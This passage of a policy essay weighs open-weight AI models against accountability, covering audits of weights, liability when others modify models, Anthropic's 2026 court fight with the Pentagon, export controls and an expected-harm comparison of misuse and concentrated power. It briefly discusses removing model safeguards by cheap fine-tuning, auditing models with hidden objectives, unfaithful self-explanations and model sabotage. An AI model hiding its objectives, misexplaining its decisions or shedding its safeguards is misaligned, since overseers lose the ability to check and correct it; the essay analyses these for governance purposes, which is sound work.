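Suppose an employer uses an open-weight model to score job applications. Researchers download the model and find that it gives native speakers an average of 60 points and equally qualified second-language writers an average of 56. In both groups, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

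- If the employer rejects everyone below 60, it rejects 50% of native speakers and 66% of the others.
- If it rejects everyone below 40, it rejects about 2% of native speakers and 5% of the others.

The researchers can measure the four-point gap, but without the cut-off score they cannot tell whether it causes the employer to turn away a sixth of the second group or only a few in every hundred. Only the employer can provide that score.

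Published weights can help outsiders check an explanation of a decision, though publishing them does not oblige anyone to give one. If an employer says its model ignores an applicant's age, an expert can use the weights to test the claim. Asking the model is a poor substitute. Casper and colleagues point out that language models' explanations of their own decisions often do not match the process that produced those decisions.

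Access to the weights can also help a court or regulator reach a judgement, since experts for both sides can examine the same model. The deployer would still have to disclose which version it used and what instructions it gave the model.

Outsiders who find a problem by checking a model's weights still need another way to impose consequences. The victims of Robodebt, for example, could see what was wrong with the arithmetic, but they needed a ruling that the department could not ignore. Bovens counts a damaged reputation as a consequence, so a published finding can sometimes be enough. The research on R1 described above does not seem to have hurt DeepSeek much, perhaps because customers who want cheap code do not care what a model says about Tiananmen Square. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek overtook Google in text requests on OpenRouter in August 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

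### Responsibility for modified models

Open weights can also make accountability harder, because other people can change the model. Three companies had trained the model that Rager and colleagues tested in compressed form. Meta trained the original Llama, DeepSeek retrained it on R1's answers, and Perplexity retrained it again to remove the censorship. Compression then brought some of the censorship back. If a school used this copy and it misled pupils about Chinese history, each company could reasonably blame somebody else. Perplexity could say its version had worked before compression, and the school could say it had chosen a model advertised as uncensored.

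The simplest answer is to hold the deployer responsible for the results, whoever made the model. An agency that decides people's benefits should not escape blame because a stranger altered the software it chose. This rule works well when the deployer is a known organisation with money and a reputation, but poorly when it is an anonymous criminal. It can also be unfair to a small organisation that could not have detected the fault.

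European rules only partly cover people who modify models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so its threshold is about 10^24, far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards. The rule sensibly exempts a small company that trains a model on its product catalogue, but also somebody who makes the model dangerous. It concerns duties such as documentation, so a court could still hold a modifier liable for harm under other laws.

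A public record of who changed a model, and how, would help honest companies trace a fault, but people who remove safeguards on purpose would have little reason to add their names to it.

### Vetted auditors, disclosure laws and whistleblowers

A developer can let auditors examine a model without publishing it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own tools on the model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or examine it in secure rooms on the developer's premises. They point to nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors, and to financial auditors, who handle secrets under rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

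*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of scrutiny. At the first, auditors would typically have a few weeks with several versions of a model, could switch off its safety filters, and would see some private information about the company's decisions. A more extensive audit would last months and include partial access to the model's internals, unredacted safety documents and interviews with staff. It would reveal, for example, whether managers had ignored a warning, which outsiders cannot learn from downloaded weights.

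Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should get at least 20 business days, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that in practice no frontier company appears to have given them longer. CrowdStrike, by contrast, published its findings about R1 ten months after the model's release, and nobody could end its access in the meantime. Companies also have an interest in keeping audits shallow. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

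Vetted access is better in principle for examining a developer, but only if the law guarantees it and someone other than the developer chooses the auditors. Open weights better serve researchers whom no company or government would approve.

Disclosure laws can require information that a model's weights don't contain. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training data. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Both laws mainly cover developers' conduct. Someone an agency has wrongly flagged would benefit more if the agency had to publish its error rates, its data sources and the number of people it has flagged. Such duties also need an independent check, since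 DHS was able to decide for itself that ELITE did not need the safeguards for high-impact systems.

Whistleblowers can reveal what nobody thought to ask about, such as an instruction to staff never to overrule a score. The California law protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but a caseworker in a benefits office would have to rely on general employment or whistleblower law. A whistleblower may also know only some of the facts, and an employer can dismiss the account as a misunderstanding.

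Open weights could make a caseworker's account of an agency's AI system much harder to dismiss. If the caseworker leaked the name of an open model, its instructions and the cut-off score, researchers could rebuild much of the system and test it on thousands of invented cases without the agency's cooperation. The same leak would help less if the model were closed, because the supplier could block the researchers or replace the model.

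Repeating the hidden-objective experiment with dozens of teams instead of four would show how much the weights themselves help auditors. Teams would be randomly assigned ordinary API access, an API with full control over the format, the weights alone, or the weights with training data and internal records. If teams with the full-control API did as well as teams with the weights alone, vetted access could replace publication for most audits of this kind. To test the wider claim about accountability, researchers would have to count how often a court, regulator or agency changed a decision because of evidence from downloaded weights, and compare that with how often such a change depended on compelled records or a leak.

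## Who can refuse, restrict or withdraw a model

The developer of a closed model can refuse to supply a government or set conditions on its use, whereas a government can download and use an open-weight model without anyone's agreement. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, made clearer how much a supplier's refusal can achieve.

### The contract and the two exceptions

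American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to.

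In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

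The Pentagon also worried that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the executive's questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told officials that Anthropic did not object to that use, but one of them, Emil Michael, wrote that the episode raised concerns that the company might disable its software.

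On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

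On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next day Michael, who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

### Four rulings under two laws

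Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal trial court, California | 2010 procurement law | Temporarily blocked the designation and the wider bans |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | 2018 supply-chain law | Left the designation in force while the case continued |
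| 27 August | Federal trial court, California | 2010 procurement law | Struck down the designation and the wider bans |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | 2018 supply-chain law | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

In August the Californian judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She saw no reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that officials were meanwhile discussing how to use the company's new one, Mythos. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

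In the April decision, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did not settle who was right.

In September the same court held, by a majority, that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The law covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority took this to include openly restricting what a product will do. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts of subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

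The August and September rulings only partly conflict. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the 2010 law, whose narrower definition refers to an "adversary". But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. The appeals court's explanation is plausible for the exclusion from military systems, but it does not explain why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

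On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November. For now, the 2018 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

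### What Anthropic could control

Michael warned in his risk assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered that once a model runs on the Pentagon's national security systems, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. The government offered no evidence against this. Anthropic also cannot see what officials ask the model. The government's version of Claude includes a monitor that scores each request for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.

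The government then stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely and argued instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged new version. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch but considered this insufficient, because the Pentagon needs new versions and cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber".

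A closed model on a classified network resembles an open-weight model in that its developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it. Anthropic still had influence through its training of the model, its contract, and its decision whether to supply the next version. Training can make a model refuse requests. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a solution.

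Only the contract specifically prohibited mass surveillance, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The two exceptions could deter officials who respect contracts, but if an agency had secretly broken the surveillance rule, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a lawsuit.

### Whether a company should set limits on the state

The digital rights group EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, argues that the government has a long record of surveillance based on questionable readings of the law. The Pentagon already buys commercial data on people's locations and web browsing, and AI can combine such data to infer a person's religion or politics. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. EFF concedes that nobody wants large technology companies to be responsible for protecting privacy, but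 says they must be free to protect it while Congress fails to act.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, not businesses seeking profit. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

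Thayer's argument is persuasive for weapons. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and another chief executive could use the same power to stop an army from defending an ally. The argument is weaker for secret surveillance of Americans, because voters cannot hold officials to account for surveillance they do not know about. The word "veto" also overstates Anthropic's power. The company announced its conditions in advance, and Hegseth said many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

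The ease of replacing Anthropic also weakens EFF's case, since one company's refusal protects nobody if a competitor accepts. A refusal can still force a public argument, as Anthropic's did, but the government can make refusing very expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and a smaller company might have given in. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, which represents technology companies and had filed a brief for Anthropic, makes a similar point in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

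Private limits are therefore an unreliable check, because they depend on a company's values, its finances and the courts. But an agency faces even less of a check when it runs a model it has downloaded.

### Governments that run open-weight models

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers were not authorised, but it could do nothing more because they already had the weights. A few days later, Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

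In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool built to monitor Western social media for protests about human rights in China. The users said they sent the results to Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The tool itself seemed to run at least partly on Meta's open model Llama, so although OpenAI could stop helping with the code, Meta could not stop the monitoring.

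Chinese state bodies have also adopted DeepSeek's models. The Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "AI employees" for routine office work in early 2025. Reuters reported later that year that Norinco, a state-owned weapons maker, had presented a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek. This came from Norinco's promotion, so it does not show that the army was using the vehicle in the field. Wired reported in November 2025 that the American military was also testing an open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for use on sensitive computers, where a model that needs no outside connection is especially useful.

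A supplier's refusal would probably have changed little in any of these cases. The ChatBIT researchers used a fairly weak model and could have switched to a Chinese one. DeepSeek is unlikely to refuse the Chinese state, and OpenAI already works with the Pentagon. Losing the power to refuse matters more when a repressive government can neither build nor buy a capable model. Such a government has good reason to hide which model it uses, so the shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that there are none.

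An agency that uses an open-weight model may still depend on someone else's servers, and their owner can cut off access whether the model is open or closed. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to an Israeli military unit, but only after The Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere before Microsoft acted. A ministry that runs a model on its own servers can't be cut off in this way.

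### Whether Washington could enforce a ban

Governments can also restrict who receives open models. In July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 appeared, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Amodei denied wanting such a ban. Supporters of restrictions worry about dependence on China, hidden faults and distillation of American models, while opponents rely largely on the arguments in the industry letter.

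In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology, with penalties that could have included prison.

The US government could fairly easily stop large companies from using Chinese models, because these companies have lawyers and auditors, as well as government contracts to protect. It could also order American cloud companies and download sites to stop offering the models. Removing copies that people already have would be much harder. Kimi K3's compressed weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, which fit on one two-terabyte drive and can be transferred in a little over three hours at one gigabit per second. After that, running the model on private hardware requires no contact with China.

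In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned new sales of antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, and then stopped the company from sending updates to American users. Antivirus software without updates soon stops recognising new threats, so users had a strong reason to replace it. Cutting off updates would put less pressure on users of a downloaded language model, which keeps working as well as it did on the day they downloaded it.

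Officials would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. Perplexity's retrained R1 and Cursor's coding agent are American products that draw on Chinese models. A rule covering every model derived from a Chinese one would affect products like these, whose customers may not know where the weights came from. But exempting modified models would make the rule easy to evade, because a few minutes of fine-tuning could produce a modified version.

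A ban on possessing or sharing weights might also violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, but it is unclear whether that protection extends to model weights. A ban limited to government suppliers or commercial services would be legally safer and easier to enforce.

Such a ban would therefore be more effective against law-abiding businesses than against criminals and foreign governments. It might reduce dependence on China, but it would make American customers more dependent on American suppliers. Despite talk of a ban, Chinese models still handled more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in late November.

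A government can withdraw a closed model much more easily, as the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

### Beijing's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through an API.

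Most details come from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, summarises its explanation. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology, though most AI technology would remain free to export. The rules would work as follows:

- China would ban exports of large models trained on what it classes as "core data", and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.
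- It would ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and restrict other agents above a set level of performance.
- The thresholds for large models are more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models.
- The list also includes AI chip design and the high-speed connections used in large computing clusters.

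If exceeding any one threshold is enough for the rule to apply, the compute limit will probably matter least. Training Kimi K2 used only about 3% of the compute limit, but Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit. The top-ten test could cover a smaller, more efficient model, and foreign users would miss those releases most. But a model might drop out of the top ten within months as others improve. If officials then let the developer export it, the rule would delay the best open models instead of stopping them.

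On 22 October the same account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. The ministries were collecting public comments until 15 November, so if the announcement is accurate, leading developers were seeking the state's consent before the rules were final.

Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) says that Beijing would require approval for transferring the technology itself or running it on servers overseas, but not for using a model through a website, app or API. This suits Chinese companies that earn money from API customers and a government that wants influence over those customers. It is worse for people abroad who chose an open model to keep their questions private or to avoid depending on a supplier,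 because an API offers neither benefit.

In the opinion article *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is still letting developers release open models but is making clear that it can stop them. The quick registrations support the first part of her argument. We will be better able to judge how much control Beijing wants when a developer asks to release a model in the world's top ten.

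### Old weights and new releases

Neither the US nor the Chinese government can make a downloaded model stop working, because it runs without a password from the developer or a connection to the developer's servers. If a licence is withdrawn or broken, the developer has a legal claim, but the user still has the file. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the model and has no expiry date.

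However, each new release needs a company willing to publish it and a state willing to allow it. Meta kept Muse Spark closed without any government telling it to. China's consent currently matters most because most popular open-weight models are Chinese.

Based on Epoch AI's figures, if nobody released a better open model for a year, the gap between open models and the frontier would grow from 8 points to roughly 22, or about 19 months of progress, because the frontier gains 14 points a year. In practice, American, European or Korean developers would probably make up for some of the missing releases, and users could keep improving the old weights by fine-tuning them.

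An old model is still good enough to translate documents, extract addresses or search a set of files, but it would be less useful for defending a network against attackers with newer models. A halt would also affect users unequally. A secret police force and the dissidents it watches could both keep the models they had downloaded. The police could perhaps also buy a better closed model from a domestic company, but the dissidents could not use that model without revealing their questions to the company.

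## How the two risks compare

Whether to publish a particular model's weights depends on how much publication would change each of two risks: harm by powerful governments and companies, and misuse of released models. People who disagree about open weights often argue about which risk is larger, but knowing that would not settle whether to publish. Someone who considers surveillance states the greatest threat from AI could still oppose a release that would do little about them and might help somebody make a virus. If attackers already had equally capable models, even a person most worried about engineered viruses could support the release.

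### What "bigger" would mean

The usual measure of risk is expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives has the same expected harm as the certain loss of ten. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their efforts accordingly, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

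Severity should include how long the harm lasts. If a harm does H of damage each year and has a constant chance r of ending in any year, then on average it lasts 1/r years and does H/r of damage in total. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year therefore lasts 50 years on average. Severity should also include whether the harm can be reversed, since a tribunal can at least refund an unlawful debt but nothing can reverse a death.

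A fair comparison also uses the same period, population and assumptions about safeguards for both risks. One risk is clearly bigger only if it stays bigger across the plausible range of each estimate.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. One unit of harm is the loss of a year of healthy life.

1. Automated systems make a million wrongful decisions a year. Each costs the person 0.1 units, or about five weeks, so the total is 100,000 units a year.
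2. A misuse disaster would kill 500,000 people who would otherwise have lived another 40 years each. It would cost 20 million units.
3. The two expected harms are equal if the yearly chance of a disaster is 100,000 ÷ 20,000,000, which is 0.5%, or one in 200.

Now suppose that open models would let outsiders find faults in the systems, and that this would prevent 5% of the harm from wrongful decisions, or 5,000 units a year. Publishing the models would cancel that benefit if it raised the yearly chance of a disaster by 5,000 ÷ 20,000,000, which is 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000. This threshold is much lower than one in 200.

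If publishing a model would prevent 5% of the harm from wrongful decisions, an official's view on publication may not follow from which risk she thinks is larger. An official who puts the yearly chance of a disaster from misuse at 0.1% believes that wrongful decisions do five times as much expected harm as misuse. She should still oppose publication if it accounts for more than a quarter of that 0.1%. A colleague who puts the chance at 2% believes that misuse does four times as much expected harm as wrongful decisions. He should still support publication if it accounts for less than an eightieth of that 2%, perhaps because attackers could do nearly as well with closed models. Both officials can be consistent, although each seems to be arguing against their own ranking of the risks.

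The 5% is the hardest figure to defend. It has to be a net figure, since an agency can also use a free model to make more bad decisions. It may also be too high, since publishing a model would not have stopped Robodebt. If open models prevented only 1% of the harm, an added chance of one in 20,000 would cancel the benefit. But the example leaves out other benefits of open models, such as privacy for dissidents and cheaper software.

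Judging releases one at a time can also mislead. Ten releases that each add 0.02 points to the chance of a disaster would each pass the test, but together they would add 0.2 points, or 40,000 units a year. The benefit might grow much more slowly, because the first release may already let outsiders find most of the faults they can.

If another developer is going to publish an equally capable model in six months, releasing one now affects only those six months. The benefit and the added risk both shrink, so the break-even chance stays the same, but the decision matters much less.

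### A small chance of lasting domination

The example so far leaves out the worst thing powerful people might do with AI. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a small group takes control of a country of 100 million people. If each person there loses 0.1 units a year and the regime lasts 50 years on average, the total harm is 500 million units, so the expected harm is 500,000 units a year. Adding the wrongful decisions brings the expected harm from concentrated power to 600,000 units a year, six times that from misuse with a 0.5% chance of a disaster.

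This result depends heavily on how long the regime lasts. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons why it could last much longer than past dictatorships. Human dictators die, but a government run by AI systems could keep following a dead leader's values, and a group that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals. If the regime's yearly chance of falling were 0.2% instead of 2%, it would last 500 years on average rather than 50. The expected harm would be ten times as large, even if the probability of a takeover stayed the same.

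The yearly harm is just as uncertain. 80,000 Hours considers whether it might be limited because AI would make people rich even under such a regime, and because rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to persecute critics. It does not find this very convincing, and rulers who had no reason to fear their subjects would also have little reason to treat them well.

Misuse has extreme cases too. If one disaster in a hundred were a hundred times as bad as the others, the average harm per disaster would roughly double. People who count the extreme cases of the risk they fear more, but only the ordinary cases of the other, will nearly always conclude that they were right about which is worse.

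Including the risk of domination also changes the calculation for publishing weights. If open models reduced the chance of domination by a twentieth, they would save another 25,000 units a year, and publication could add up to 0.15 points to the chance of a disaster before the benefit disappeared. If they instead raised the chance of domination by a twentieth, because a would-be ruler no longer needed a supplier's consent, they would do more harm than good even if nobody misused them. Knowing whether open models make domination more or less likely is therefore more important than knowing exactly how bad domination would be. There are plausible arguments in both directions, but nobody has measured the effect.

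### Harms with records and harms without

Courts and inquiries have counted the victims of several automated systems, including Robodebt. People can disagree about how badly each victim suffered, but the count limits how much their estimates of the total harm can differ.

Nobody has a comparable record for pandemics made with AI or governments kept in power by it. If the yearly chance of the misuse disaster is between 0.01% and 1%, its expected harm is between 2,000 and 200,000 units, or between one-fiftieth and twice the harm from wrongful decisions. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% gets an average of 0.37%. Nine-tenths of that average comes from the highest estimate, so the comparison depends mostly on how much weight they give that estimate.

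A danger can be real even if it has no record. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to use modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harms, though it acknowledges that experts disagree about how probable the severe risks are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

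The dilemma is much weaker for harms that have already happened. A government can use existing evidence to fix its debt notices, whatever it concludes about pandemics.

### What official reports and expert surveys say

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has eight sections on particular risks. Four cover malicious use: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. None of the eight is devoted to state surveillance or the concentration of power, although a foreword by an Indian minister lists concentration of power among the report's subjects.

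The 2026 edition of the safety report covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops subjects that the 2025 edition covered, such as bias and privacy. It leaves the broader effects partly to a United Nations scientific panel, which published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The safety report's focus on misuse is therefore not necessarily a judgment that misuse is the larger danger. But an official who reads only that report will learn far more about misuse than about abuse by governments.

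The report is similarly uneven on open weights. It explains how to judge a release by its marginal risk of misuse, but not how to judge how much abuse of power the release would prevent beyond what courts, auditors and journalists already prevent. Without a test for this benefit, officials can estimate only the risk.

Saeri and colleagues compared the two risks in a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw the others' ratings and anonymous reasons and could revise their own answers. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, the main question was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated only risks in which they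 said they had expertise, but all could choose three top concerns from the full list of 24.

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with relevant expertise | 84 | 80 |
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm within five years | 21% | 18% |
| 95% interval for that chance | 15.1–27.5% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Chance if governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures | 12% | 11% |
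| Share of all experts who chose it as a top concern | 26.8% | 23.5% |

These results are effectively a tie. The categories also match the two dangers in the debate about open weights only loosely. "Power centralisation" includes the unfair distribution of AI's economic benefits, while surveillance is grouped with disinformation in a separate category, which 22.1% of the experts chose as a top concern. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers a government's autonomous weapons as well as a lone attacker with a downloaded model.

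The severity scale also makes the two risks hard to compare because it puts very different harms in the same category. Harm counted as catastrophic if it reached more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", so a wave of cyberattacks could be catastrophic without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the near-equal severity scores would greatly understate the danger of concentrated power.

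For the same reason, the survey's percentages don't fit the worked example. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, nine times the break-even chance of 0.5%, but much of that chance may come from expensive cyberattacks rather than mass deaths.

The percentages may also be too high. The experts were not trained forecasters, some volunteered for the survey, and people who specialise in a danger may worry about it more than others. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they used a much higher threshold of around 800 million deaths. The comparison between the two categories is probably more reliable than either percentage, since similar biases should affect both.

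*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) lists misinformation, growing inequality and authoritarian control among the risks that most concerned AI researchers in an earlier survey.

In their 2025 survey, Saeri and colleagues did not ask about open weights or which measures would work, so their results bear only on which danger is larger in total. A government with limited money might do more good by reducing the smaller risk if that risk is much easier to reduce.

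### Who bears the harm

A common objection to adding up harms is that the total leaves out who suffers them. In the worked example, publication leaves total expected harm unchanged when it prevents 5,000 units of harm and adds 5,000 units of expected harm from disasters. But the benefit goes to people who would have suffered wrongful decisions, while the added risk falls on everybody, including people in countries that had no say in the release. The division is even clearer for open image generators, which don't benefit the people shown in sexual images made without their consent.

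The people who face the harm are often not those who can prevent it. The experts in the 2025 survey judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and said AI developers and governments were most responsible for addressing them. One expert pointed out that a bank with a biased model is at risk, but less so than a person it refuses a loan.

Analysts can answer part of this objection by reporting the harm to each group separately, or by giving more weight to people who are already badly off. If harm to benefit claimants were given triple weight, the harm from wrongful decisions would total 300,000 units, and the break-even chance of a disaster would rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. But a pandemic would probably also hit poor people hardest, so the same weighting would increase its total harm too. A government that refuses to make this calculation still chooses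 who faces which risk when it allows or blocks a release.

The part of the objection about rights is harder to answer. Many people believe that a government must not take money unlawfully from its citizens, however much others benefit, and no weighting can express that belief. But a government rarely has to choose between respecting this right and preventing a pandemic, because it can stop sending unlawful debt notices without publishing or withholding any model.
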